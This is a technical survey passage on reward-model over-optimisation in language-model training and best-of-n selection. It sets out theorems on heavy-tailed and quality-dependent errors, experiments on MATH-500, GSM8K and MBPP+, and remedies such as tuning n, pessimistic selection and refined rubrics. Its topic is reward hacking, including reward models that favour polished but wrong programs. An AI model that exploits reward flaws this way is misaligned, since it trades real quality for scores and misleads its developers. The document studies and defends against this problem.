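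In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that this becomes a serious problem for advanced agents. Their reference model is a Bayesian predictor of what a trusted person would do. In an unfamiliar situation the predictor is uncertain, so it must give some probability to many kinds of behaviour, including some that the person would never choose. A capable agent could then get a high reward through such behaviour at a modest KL divergence.

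Cohen and colleagues accept that current systems are too weak to fail exactly as the theory describes, but they fine-tuned a language model and found signs that the theory could be relevant in practice. They propose replacing the principle "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

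## What an extremely high score says about true quality

Best-of-n doesn't change the model's weights, but it can still make answers worse because it selects those the reward model scores highest. If the reward model's errors are independent of quality, the tail of the error distribution determines whether the highest-scoring answers are the best available, somewhat better than average, or average. If errors are larger for bad answers, the highest-scoring answers can be the worst. In public data on 13 reward models, selecting from up to 32 answers usually helped and clearly failed only on programming problems. The proposed remedies require either labels of true quality or assumptions about how scores relate to it.

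### Keeping only answers above a threshold

Besides KL-penalised training, Kwa and colleagues analyse a simpler procedure that keeps any answer whose proxy reward U = V + X exceeds a threshold t, where V is the true utility and X is the error. This procedure involves no training, so the distributions of V and X fully determine the result.

Theorem 5 gives conditions under which, with heavy-tailed errors, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true quality V of the selected answers back to the average of all answers. V and the error X must be independent, and V must have a finite mean. X must be subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed and means that when the sum of two independent draws is very large, one huge draw is almost always responsible. The tail of V must also be light enough compared with that of X that tᵖ × P(V > t)/P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows,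 for some p > 1.

Theorem 6 covers cases where the tail of the error X shrinks so fast that P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to zero, as in a normal distribution. If the true quality V is independent of X and has a finite mean but no upper limit, the average V of the selected answers grows without limit as the threshold rises.

The results differ because the tail of the error distribution determines how much a higher V helps an answer pass a high threshold. An answer with V = 1 passes a threshold t if its error exceeds t − 1, while an answer with V = 0 needs an error above t. With standard normal errors and a threshold of 10, the better answer is about 15,000 times as likely to pass. With the 1/t³ tail from earlier, a very high threshold hardly favours the better answer, which is only 1.37 times as likely to pass at a threshold of 10 and 1.03 times as likely at 100.

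If V is standard normal and the errors have this 1/t³ tail, the average V of the selected answers is about 1.3 at a threshold of 3, 0.31 at 10 and 0.03 at 100. With standard normal errors, it would be 5.1 at a threshold of 10. Selection still raises the average V when errors are heavy-tailed, but moderate selection raises it more than extreme selection does.

Neither theorem covers errors with exponential tails. With a tail of exp(−t), the better answer is 2.72 times as likely to pass at any threshold above 1, so selection still helps, but raising the threshold further does not make it more effective.

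### Best-of-n as an average over score quantiles

Best-of-n has no fixed threshold, but a larger n has a similar effect. For one prompt, let u be the fraction of the reference model's answers that score below a given answer, and let Q(u) be the average true utility of answers at quantile u. If there are no ties, the winner's quantile has the density n uⁿ⁻¹, as derived earlier, so

average true utility of best-of-n = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du.

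*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) used this approach to study how selection fails. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao et al., 2026) turned it into a test of reward models.

The share of best-of-n winners that come from the top 1% of scores is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 8% for n = 8, 47% for n = 64 and 92% for n = 256. Most measures of a reward model's accuracy average over all answers, so they give little weight to the top 1%, even though nearly half the winners come from it at n = 64.

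Suppose Q(u) = u up to the 99th percentile, but Q(u) = 0 for the highest-scoring 1% of answers. This lowers the average quality of a random answer only from 0.50 to 0.49. With best-of-10, average quality is 0.81, but it falls to 0.51 with best-of-64 and 0.08 with best-of-256. Khalaf and colleagues use the term "inference-time reward hacking" for this kind of over-optimisation, which is caused by selection alone.

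The identity also gives the value of one more sample. Going from n to n + 1 changes the average true utility by

∫₀¹ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u),

where uⁿ(1 − u) is the chance that the current best answer is below quantile u and the new one is above it. This chance is greatest at u = n/(n + 1). Whether a 65th sample helps therefore depends mainly on whether Q is rising or falling around the 98.5th percentile.

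Gui and colleagues prove that average true utility, plotted against n, cannot have more turning points than Q. If Q never falls, drawing more samples never lowers average true utility. If Q rises and then falls, average true utility does too, and the best n is the first at which another sample stops helping.

True utility under best-of-n can have more than one turning point, even when the true reward is bounded and non-negative. This contradicts a stronger claim by Khalaf and colleagues, that it has at most one. For example, suppose Q is 0 for the lower half of answers, 1 from the 50th to the 90th percentile, 0 from there to the 99.9th, and 1 above that. Average true utility then rises from 0.40 at n = 1 to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to 0.05 at n = 45, and rises again to 0.63 at n = 1,000. A single peak is still a reasonable working assumption when Q itself has one.

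### Three kinds of error tail

How Q behaves at extremely high scores depends on the errors. Gui and colleagues assume that true utility is bounded and that the proxy reward equals true utility plus an independent error. An extremely high score can come from high quality or a large error, and the shape of the error tail determines how much more likely the high-quality explanation is.

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, with V = 1, and half are wrong, with V = 0. A correct answer that scores s has an error of s − 1, and a wrong one has an error of s. The odds that an answer scoring s is correct are therefore p(s − 1)/p(s), where p is the density of the errors. The table gives the resulting probabilities.

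| Score | Normal error, standard deviation 1 | Laplace error, scale 1 | Student-t error, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 98.9% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 73% | 51% |

With normal errors, true quality approaches its maximum as the score rises. With Laplace errors, which have exponential tails on both sides, quality levels off. With Student-t errors, which are heavy-tailed, quality returns to the average of all answers.

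The general result uses the slope of −ln p(x), the rate at which larger errors become less likely. Let λ be the limit of this slope for very large errors. The average quality of the highest-scoring answers then approaches

average of V exp(λV) / average of exp(λV),

where both averages are over the reference model's answers. For normal errors λ is infinite, for Laplace errors with scale b it is 1/b, and for typical heavy-tailed errors it is zero.

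This expression is the average true utility after exponential tilting by V, with β = 1/λ. With Laplace errors of scale b, selecting extreme scores therefore gives the same average quality as the optimum of KL-penalised training on an accurate reward with β = b. Larger errors lower this plateau. Laplace errors are light-tailed under the definition used earlier, so when quality is bounded, light tails and independence do not guarantee that selection finds the best answers.

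Reaching the maximum can also be slow, because the highest of n normal errors grows only like √(2 ln n), so each further improvement needs many more samples. Heavy-tailed errors can do damage with far fewer samples. When correct and wrong answers are equally common, Gui and colleagues calculate that the best n is 5 for Student-t errors with 1 degree of freedom, 11 with 3, and between 22 and 24 with 5. Tripling the scale of the errors hardly changes these values but reduces how much selection helps.

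### When errors are larger for bad answers

Normal errors are safe in this model only because their spread is the same at every level of quality. Suppose instead that errors have a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers and 2 for wrong ones, again with half the answers correct. The reward model still scores a correct answer higher than a wrong one 67% of the time.

Among answers that score 2, 67% are correct. The share falls to 45% at a score of 3, 14% at 4 and 1.5% at 5. To score 5, a correct answer needs a scoring error four standard deviations above the mean, while a wrong answer needs one only two and a half above. Half of all answers are correct, so choosing answers that score 5 is much worse than choosing at random.

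The logarithm of a normal density falls with the squared distance from the mean, divided by twice the variance. At an extreme score s, a difference in variance between quality levels therefore changes the log-likelihood in proportion to s², while a difference in quality with equal variances changes it only in proportion to s. Gui and colleagues prove that if one quality level has a larger error variance than all the others, the highest-scoring answers end up at that level. If that level is below average, best-of-n eventually does worse than a random choice as n grows.

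The counterexample from Kwa and colleagues in which only ordinary answers had errors works the same way, except that selection led to fairly good answers instead of bad ones. It seems plausible that real reward models make larger errors on bad answers, since there are many ways to be wrong and training data can cover only some of them. But if errors are largest for the best answers, the same mechanism makes selection more effective.

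### Defects that small samples cannot reveal

A defect in the top fraction δ of scores affects best-of-n only if at least one of the n samples falls there, which has probability 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ. If two reward models have the same Q below quantile 1 − δ, their best-of-n results can differ by at most this probability times the range of true utility, or about nδ times the range when nδ is small. A defect in the top 0.1% can therefore lower the result by at most 1% of the range at n = 10, but by up to 63% at n = 1,000.

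In the earlier example, if only the top 0.1% of answers are worthless, best-of-64 has an average quality of 0.92, but best-of-1,000 averages 0.37. The loss becomes large when n reaches about 1/δ, where δ is the fraction of answers that are worthless, although quality can start to decline earlier if more samples would add little improvement.

Gui and colleagues prove that measuring a best-of-n curve up to some n cannot rule out a fall in quality at larger n. Even if errors are normally distributed on all but one answer in a million, heavy-tailed errors on those rare answers eventually bring quality back to the average as n grows. But if a developer never draws more than 32 answers, a defect in the top 0.1% can lower quality by at most about 3% of its range.

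### Synthetic tests

Gui and colleagues checked the theory in 162 synthetic settings, combining three distributions of true quality, nine kinds of error and six levels of correlation between score and quality. For each setting, they simulated 20,000 sets of 512 candidate answers. As the number of candidates, n, increased, average quality clearly peaked and then fell in 69 settings. It was highest at n = 512 in 58 settings, and in the other 35 it levelled off or the result was unclear.

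The 54 settings with uniformly distributed quality match the theory most closely. With normal errors, quality was highest at n = 512 at every correlation. Quality never clearly fell with Laplace errors, but it always did with Student-t errors that had 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality kept rising up to n = 512. The theory predicts that it eventually returns to the average, so someone who saw only those curves could conclude that more samples were safe when they were not.

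A higher correlation delayed the fall in quality and made it smaller, but did not prevent it. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from n = 12 to n = 32 and reduced the subsequent drop from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of quality.

In 12 further settings, errors were normally distributed, but their spread depended on quality. Quality clearly fell in four of the six settings where worse answers had larger errors. In the worst of these four, best-of-512 did worse than random selection. In another, the reward model still ranked 83% of pairs correctly. These simulations confirm the mathematics where its assumptions hold, but they can't show which kind of error real reward models make.

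### Failures with real reward models

In a controlled test on real answers, Gui and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems from MATH-500 and 1,319 school-level problems from GSM8K. Four open reward models scored the same answers, once with the question and once without it. When the reward models were given the question, selecting answers by score did not lower accuracy by a statistically clear amount on either benchmark.

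The Tulu-3 8B reward model failed clearly on MATH-500 when it scored answers without the question. Accuracy peaked at n = 4 and had dropped by six percentage points at n = 256. The top 1% of answers by score were correct 3.1 percentage points less often than the average answer, but 5.4 points more often when the question was included.

When Gui and colleagues replaced the question with a note that it had been omitted and kept the usual conversation format, the clear fall disappeared. This suggests that the missing question was not the main cause. The original test without the question had presented the answer as if the user had written it, so they think the changed format may have contributed to the failure. In either case, the reward model was used in a way its developers did not intend, so the result is weak evidence about normal use.

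The public answer pools are more informative. They contain 32 answers per prompt from four language models on five benchmarks, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on each benchmark. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the four highest-scoring answers were correct at least as often as the average answer. The six exceptions were all on MBPP+, a benchmark of Python programming problems.

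| Reward model on MBPP+ | Correct ranking of pairs | Best n | Accuracy lost by n = 32, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 |
| Starling 7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2 7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 |
| Nemotron 340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 |

Four of the six reward models ranked wrong programs above correct ones more often than not, so selection hurt from the second sample onwards. Most of these failures were therefore not confined to the highest scores of an otherwise good reward model. Only Eurus showed a statistically clear rise followed by a fall. Kwa and colleagues found that the same Starling 7B reward model had light-tailed scores on chatbot text, but it still favoured wrong programs.

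The wrong programs with high scores looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs, and more of them had valid syntax, defined the requested function and included a description of it. Fewer contained examples or checks of the result. These are correlations in one set of answers, so they do not establish which features raise the reward models' scores.

Failures were rare in the public pools, but with only 32 answers per prompt, the pools are too small to detect defects much rarer than one answer in 32. Experiments with more samples and other reward models have found failures outside code. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) found that when the OASST reward model chose the best of n answers to GSM8K math problems, accuracy first rose and then fell as n increased.

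### Setting n or the strength of selection from labels

The simplest remedy is to use a smaller n. Gui and colleagues split each public pool in half and used the correctness labels in one half to check the top four answers. If these were worse than average, they used the same half to choose the best n up to 32, then tested that n on the other half. Otherwise they kept n = 32.

This raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 percentage points in the six problem cases, but by only 0.85 points across all 65. A softer form of selection, tuned on the same labels, raised it by 9.2 and 0.7 points respectively. The check also had little advantage over simpler ones. The quality of the top answers and ordinary ranking accuracy both predicted well where a limit on n would help, and the difference between them was within the margin of error. The spread of the top scores, which needs no labels, predicted this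 poorly.

The labels should come from the same task and the same language model. On MBPP+, the four answers Eurus scored highest were correct 13 percentage points more often than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them, but 13 points less often when Claude 3 Haiku did. So a limit chosen using one model's answers could be wrong for another's.

Khalaf and colleagues propose a tuning method called HedgeTune. It needs a sample of answers with both proxy scores and true scores, which developers use once to estimate Q. The method then finds the n at which the average true utility stops rising by solving

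∫₀¹ Q(u) (1 + n ln u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

When Q has several turning points, this equation can have several solutions, so developers should compare the true utility at each solution and at the ends of the range. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a stronger reward model or a language-model judge could supply the true scores, but their mistakes would then affect the choice of n.

HedgeTune also works with soft best-of-n, which draws n answers and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0 every answer is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. Tuning λ reduces the influence of misleading top scores while keeping the larger sample. A third option, Best-of-Poisson, draws a random number of answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. When scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of that of the tilted optimum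 with the same average score.

In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to a single summarisation prompt and set the true scores to fall as the proxy scores rose among the top answers. Even when this affected only the top 5%, tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from roughly n = 50. In another experiment, they trained small reward models on comparisons labelled by a larger one, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. Tuning recovered the peak true reward where over-optimisation appeared, but when the small model's scores conflicted with the larger one's throughout, the best setting was not to select at all.

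### Pessimistic selection

Huang and colleagues instead change the selection rule so that increasing n cannot reduce true quality without limit. Their analysis starts from ε², the average squared reward error on the reference model's answers. Best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely, so the average squared error of its selected answers is at most nε², and their average absolute error is at most √n × ε. With ε = 0.1, this bound is 0.1 for a single sample and 1 for n = 100, which is the whole range if scores lie between 0 and 1.

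A larger n also makes it more likely that the samples include a good answer, so a developer has to balance the two effects. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, even the best n leaves a shortfall in quality of about ε^(2/3), while the best possible method leaves a shortfall of about ε, ignoring constants and logarithms. For ε = 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001. If good answers do not need to become much more likely than they were, best-of-n with a well-chosen n comes close to the best possible result.

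Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, applies the χ² penalty from the previous section at the point of selection. It aims to multiply each answer's probability by

(r − λ)/β if r > λ, and 0 otherwise,

where β sets how cautious the rule is and λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The algorithm draws n answers to estimate λ, then draws more and accepts each with a probability proportional to its multiplier. It returns the first answer that it accepts. Suppose the first four answers score 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 1, and β = 0.25. Then λ is 0.37 and the multipliers are 0, 0.53, 0.93 and 2.53, so the top score gets 63% of the weight instead of all of it.

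For a fixed β, quality can fall as n grows, but never below the guaranteed level. On GSM8K, accuracy levelled off under this rule, whereas it declined under best-of-n. The method needs a suitable β and scores with a known maximum. The ideal β depends on the reward error and on how well the reference model covers good answers. Developers usually know neither, so they have to tune β.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reply that win rate is a more natural goal than average reward when people judge answers by comparing them. Best-of-n is still vulnerable to reward hacking under this goal. They propose a simple variant that provably eliminates reward hacking while keeping optimal statistical performance, but acknowledge it may be too conservative in practice.

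### Best-of-Tails and another meaning of "heavy tail"

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) argues that neither soft best-of-n nor pessimistic selection suits every prompt. Its method chooses between the two based on the scores near the top.

They use "heavy tail" in a different sense from Kwa and colleagues. They assume scores between 0 and 1, and call the tail heavy if many answers score close to 1. In their model, the chance that an answer scores within g of the maximum is g^(1/κ), so a larger κ means more answers near the maximum. For κ = 4, 32% of answers score above 0.99. For κ = 0.25, only one in 100 million does. Bounded scores are always light-tailed in the sense used in the rest of this discussion, and a large κ does not imply that any error is extreme.

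For each prompt, Best-of-Tails samples n answers and estimates κ by applying the Hill estimator to their distances from the maximum score. It then sets

α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀),

where κ₀ is a reference value, such as the median κ across prompts. It weights each answer by [1 + (α − 1) r/λ]^(1/(α − 1)) and draws one at random according to these weights. When α is near 1, the weights are exponential, as in soft best-of-n. When α is near 2, they rise only linearly. With λ = 0.1, an answer that scores 1 is 2.7 times as likely to win as one that scores 0.9 under exponential weights, but only 1.1 times as likely under linear ones.

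This caution makes some sense when scores cluster near the maximum, because tiny differences decide the winner and may be mostly noise. But the answers with those scores could also all be excellent. The method uses only the proxy scores, which are not enough to separate these cases. Gui and colleagues found that their own measure based only on scores predicted failures poorly, though they did not test Best-of-Tails because the public pools lacked suitably scaled scores.

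Hsu and colleagues tested the method on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and open-ended instructions, with n up to 1,024. Best-of-n and soft best-of-n typically improved true reward at first and then reduced it. Pessimistic selection stopped improving early, while Best-of-Tails reached higher true reward without the later decline. However, the experiments understate what pessimistic selection can achieve if they used the rule as Hsu and colleagues write it. That form weights answers in proportion to their scores and omits the threshold λ from Huang and colleagues' version. For the four scores above, it would give the best answer 43% of the weight, and no choice of its parameter could raise that.

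Best-of-Tails selects answers without quality labels, but developers still need validation data to set λ, κ₀ and the number of top scores used to estimate κ. Hsu and colleagues also warn that scores with several separate clusters can distort this estimate, and that it can be noisy with fewer than 50 samples. The method is therefore a poor fit for small values of n, where selection takes the least compute.

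## How accurate a reward model must be among the best answers

A reward model that ranks 96% of pairs of answers correctly can produce a worse fine-tuned model than one that ranks only 19% correctly, because strong optimisation depends mostly on which answers get the highest scores. Since 2022, experiments have repeatedly found that the true quality of answers rises and then falls as optimisation continues. Larger reward models, more comparisons, more detailed scoring criteria and ensembles can delay or reduce the fall, but none reliably prevents it. A reward model must also give clearly different scores to the answers that the language model currently produces, or training hardly changes those answers.

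### Scaling laws for over-optimisation

Measuring over-optimisation with human judges is expensive because each measurement needs many new judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human annotators with a 6-billion-parameter "gold-standard" reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels and optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies. They treated the gold score as true utility, so they could measure the true utility of any answer.

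They wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and found that these formulas fitted the gold reward well:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b ln d)

The coefficients a and b differ between the two methods. Roughly, a sets the initial gain and b the later decline. The gold reward falls back to its starting level at four times the KL divergence at which it peaks under the first formula, and at about 7.4 times under the second.

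Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error rather than deriving them. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

Larger reward models did better. In reinforcement learning, the same value of the coefficient *a* fitted reward models of every size, while *b* fell smoothly as the reward model grew, so the gold reward reached a higher peak at a larger KL divergence. The size of the model being trained mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

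Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n, both when it raised the gold reward and when it lowered it. Plots of gold reward against proxy reward looked more alike for the two methods. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how strongly different methods optimise. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training earlier, although this result may depend on the training settings.

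### Later revisions

In the 2022 study, reward models improved with more training comparisons, but the improvement followed no simple formula. Those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose such a law. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of different responses are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average true reward can rise by at most

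σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With M = 300,000 and p = 0.001, the second term is 6.4, so a KL divergence above 6.4 nats cannot raise this limit any further. A developer should therefore let the KL budget grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with each proxy. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation and a line in ln M explained 99.0%, which is too close to distinguish them, but √(ln M) fit better for the larger proxies. Over this range, the data grow 500-fold but √(ln M) grows by only 40%. The experiment added data by adding prompts,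 with 300 comparisons for each, so it does not show whether more comparisons on the same prompts would help as much.

This theory explains why true reward has a ceiling, but not why it can decline. Its proxy is the expected true reward given the comparisons, and optimising such a proxy never lowers expected true reward. Real reward models are not calibrated this way.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) replaces the rough rule that reward rises with the square root of the KL divergence. It proves that the tilted optimum raises average reward by exactly β times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. In its tests on summarisation and safety, best-of-n came close to the best possible reward at every KL divergence, but needed almost 10,000 samples per prompt to do so at the highest ones. PPO, GRPO and DPO (a method that trains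 directly on preference pairs) fell well short, which supports the earlier finding that reinforcement learning uses KL divergence inefficiently.

### Over-optimisation without heavy tails

These declines are puzzling because the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed, and light-tailed errors should not lower true utility if they are independent of it. When true utility V and reward error X are independent and normal, Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of proxy reward comes with an average rise in V of

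variance of V / (variance of V + variance of X).

This is always positive, so the errors behind the fall in gold reward must have been dependent on V or not normal.

Gao and colleagues and Kwa and colleagues both favour the view that a reward model's errors depend on an answer's true quality. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Its errors would then be largest on answers that are worse because they are too long.

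The evidence for this explanation is mostly indirect. A fall in gold reward alone does not show whether errors are dependent or heavy-tailed, and the tails were measured on different reward models. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) gives better evidence that errors grow during optimisation. Its reward models differed only in their random seeds and were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but they agreed less about the new outputs as reinforcement learning went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

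Disagreement shows that some of the reward models are wrong, but not that their errors are larger on worse answers. A more direct test would use a gold reward model to calculate V and X for the same answers throughout training. Researchers could then check the tail of X and how X relates to V.

### How errors at the top get exponential weight

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang and colleagues analyse dependent errors in a simplified setting where the true reward determines the proxy reward exactly, through a map f. Both rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 over the reference model's answers, so each equals the answer's rank. An error can therefore change the order of answers but not the overall distribution of scores.

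Their Theorem 1 shows that the KL divergence at the tilted optimum depends only on β, not on f. The chance of beating a fresh answer from the reference model is

∫₀¹ g(u) exp(u/β) du / [β(exp(1/β) − 1)],

where g(u) is the true rank of the answer with proxy rank u, so g is the inverse of f. The formula averages true ranks with weights that grow exponentially with the proxy rank. At 1/β = 10, the top 10% of proxy ranks get 63% of the weight and the bottom half gets 0.7%. At 1/β = 100, the top 10% get more than 99.99%.

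The table applies the formula to several kinds of ranking error. The KL divergence is 1.30 nats at 1/β = 10 and 3.61 nats at 1/β = 100.

| Error in the ranking | Pairs ranked correctly | Win rate, 1/β = 10 | Win rate, 1/β = 100 | Limit as β → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Top 10% in reverse order | 99% | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Top half in reverse order | 75% | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
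| Worst half in reverse order | 75% | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Worst 90% in reverse order | 19% | 0.64 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Best 1% and worst 1% swapped | 96% | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.01 |

Reversing the ranking of the best half of answers affects as many pairs as reversing the ranking of the worst half, but only the first does lasting damage. This supports the paper's main point that errors among high-scoring answers matter most.

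Zhang and colleagues also write that the win rate "collapses" as KL divergence grows if the proxy is inaccurate at the top, which is too strong for a proxy that reverses the order of the top 10% of answers. In that case, the win rate peaks at about 0.925 near 2.3 nats and then falls towards 0.90, because even the worst answer in the top 10% beats 90% of the reference model's answers. In general, if the proxy reverses the top fraction c, the win rate approaches 1 − c, so it ends below one half only if the proxy reverses more than half of all answers.

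In the last row, a much smaller error causes a real collapse. Keeping bad answers out of the reward model's highest scores matters more than ordering excellent answers correctly.

### What changes when errors are noisy

Real reward models can give different scores to equally good answers. The formula still works if g(u) is the average true rank at proxy rank u, as in the previous section's description of best-of-n. But with this noise, ranking the best answers correctly among themselves is no longer enough. Suppose a reward model orders the best 10% perfectly but gives its highest scores to answers drawn at random from the other 90%. If these make up 1% of all answers, the win rate at 1/β = 100 is about 0.65 instead of 0.99. In the paper's noiseless setting, a reward model that scores the top 10% correctly cannot rank worse answers above them.

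The evenly spread scores also rule out the enormous errors that make heavy tails dangerous. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive a formula without either restriction. Rearranged, it states that training on the proxy reward instead of true utility, at the same β, changes average V by

covariance of V and exp(X/β) / average of exp(X/β),

where the covariance and the average are over the answers of a model optimally trained on true utility.

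Suppose this well-trained model would give excellent answers (V = 3) and mediocre ones (V = 1) equally often, and β = 0.5. If the reward model scores the mediocre answers 1 too high, their odds are multiplied by exp(2), or about 7.4, and average V falls from 2 to 1.24. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the loss as growing exponentially with the size of the error, but errors that are independent of V still cancel out, however large.

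How accurate a reward model must be therefore depends on β. Among answers that a well-trained model would often give, an error the size of β changes an answer's odds by a factor of 2.7. If such a model would give a bad answer once in a million attempts, the reward model must overrate that answer by about 14β for it to become as common as all other answers combined. Halving β halves the error needed for either effect.

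Developers can use the same approach to compare reward models before training if they have samples from the reference model, proxy scores and a trusted measure of quality. In the paper's tests without reward error, estimates of the reward gain typically settled within 1,000 samples per prompt, but they needed more when β was small, which is also when rare, high-scoring answers matter most.

### Rubrics that separate excellent answers

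It is difficult to make a reward model more accurate among the best answers because the model being trained rarely produces excellent ones. Stronger models can supply them, but the reward model may then learn superficial features of those answers. In a health experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained one reward model on pairs of the base model's own answers and another on pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model trained with the first reward model won 26.8% of comparisons, and the model trained with the second won 22.4%.

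One proposal is to use rubrics instead. A rubric is a list of yes-or-no criteria for one prompt, each with a weight. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is their share of the total weight. To refine a rubric, GPT-4.1 compares two answers and adds or rewrites criteria to distinguish them. When refinement is repeated, each round compares the two answers that currently score highest.

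One prompt described a girl with chills, double vision and a swollen optic disc. Two answers correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes, and both scored 18 out of 20. The refined rubric also required urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer mentioned. With this and other changes, the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B-Base using GRPO with a KL penalty weight of 0.01. GPT-4.1 compared the trained model's answers with those from Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. "Good" answers for refining the rubrics came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and "diverse" ones from 16 leading models. The table gives win rates in per cent.

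| Training | General prompts | LMArena prompts | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 4.1 | 10.8 | 5.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on great answers | 35.9 | 29.6 | 25.8 | 26.0 |
| Initial rubrics | 31.3 | 29.7 | 21.7 | 37.2 |
| Refined with one good pair | 33.5 | 32.8 | 22.4 | 39.1 |
| Refined with one great pair | 36.8 | 33.1 | 26.5 | 42.2 |
| Refined with four great pairs | 38.7 | 34.7 | 31.4 | 48.9 |
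| Refined with four great and diverse pairs | 39.7 | 35.1 | 34.4 | 49.6 |

Better and more varied answers gave better rubrics in every column. In longer runs on health and finance, win rates peaked early and then fell quickly with the initial rubrics or those refined with one pair. Refining with four diverse pairs made the decline come much later but did not eliminate over-optimisation.

The rubrics' accuracy only partly explains these gains. On pairs of strong answers, agreement with GPT-4.1 rose from 40.3% for the initial rubrics to 49.2% with four great pairs. Four diverse pairs gave the best win rates, but agreement with them was slightly lower, at 47.9%. On pairs of weaker answers, agreement rose less, from 66.2% to 69.8% with diverse pairs. Accuracy therefore improved most on strong answers, where it matters most in theory, but even the best rubrics were far from ranking those answers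 reliably.

The researchers deliberately used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the results, so that disagreement between writer and judge would not obscure the effect of refinement. Some of the gain may therefore come from matching GPT-4.1's preferences. That is probably not the whole explanation, because scores on HealthBench, which uses criteria chosen by experts, also rose from 0.300 with the initial rubrics to 0.351 with the best ones. The judge's results alone would be weak evidence, because training the ordinary reward model on both the base model's and Gemini's answers raised its win rate from 26.8% to 30.7% but left the HealthBench score unchanged.

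### Reward variance

Even a perfectly accurate reward can train a model poorly if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers that the model usually produces. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, extend earlier work on vanishing gradients to show how slow training can become. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

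(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

The variance is measured across the starting model's answers to each prompt. Dividing it by 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer. The minimum time applies to true utility as well as proxy reward.

Two reward models can rank answers identically but give rewards with different variances. Scores of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 put three answers in the same order as scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, but vary far less. Best-of-n picks the same answer with either set of scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. But Razin and colleagues prove in a simplified setting that reinforcement learning can be arbitrarily slower with a perfectly accurate reward model than with an almost completely inaccurate one that gives a high score to one good answer.

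They tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, using a stronger reward model's scores as true utility. To make an accurate but unhelpful reward, they compressed the differences between the true scores without changing their order. On a common scale, this reward had a variance of 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for five ordinary reward models. Training on it raised true utility much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the ordinary models raised true utility more than training on true utility itself.

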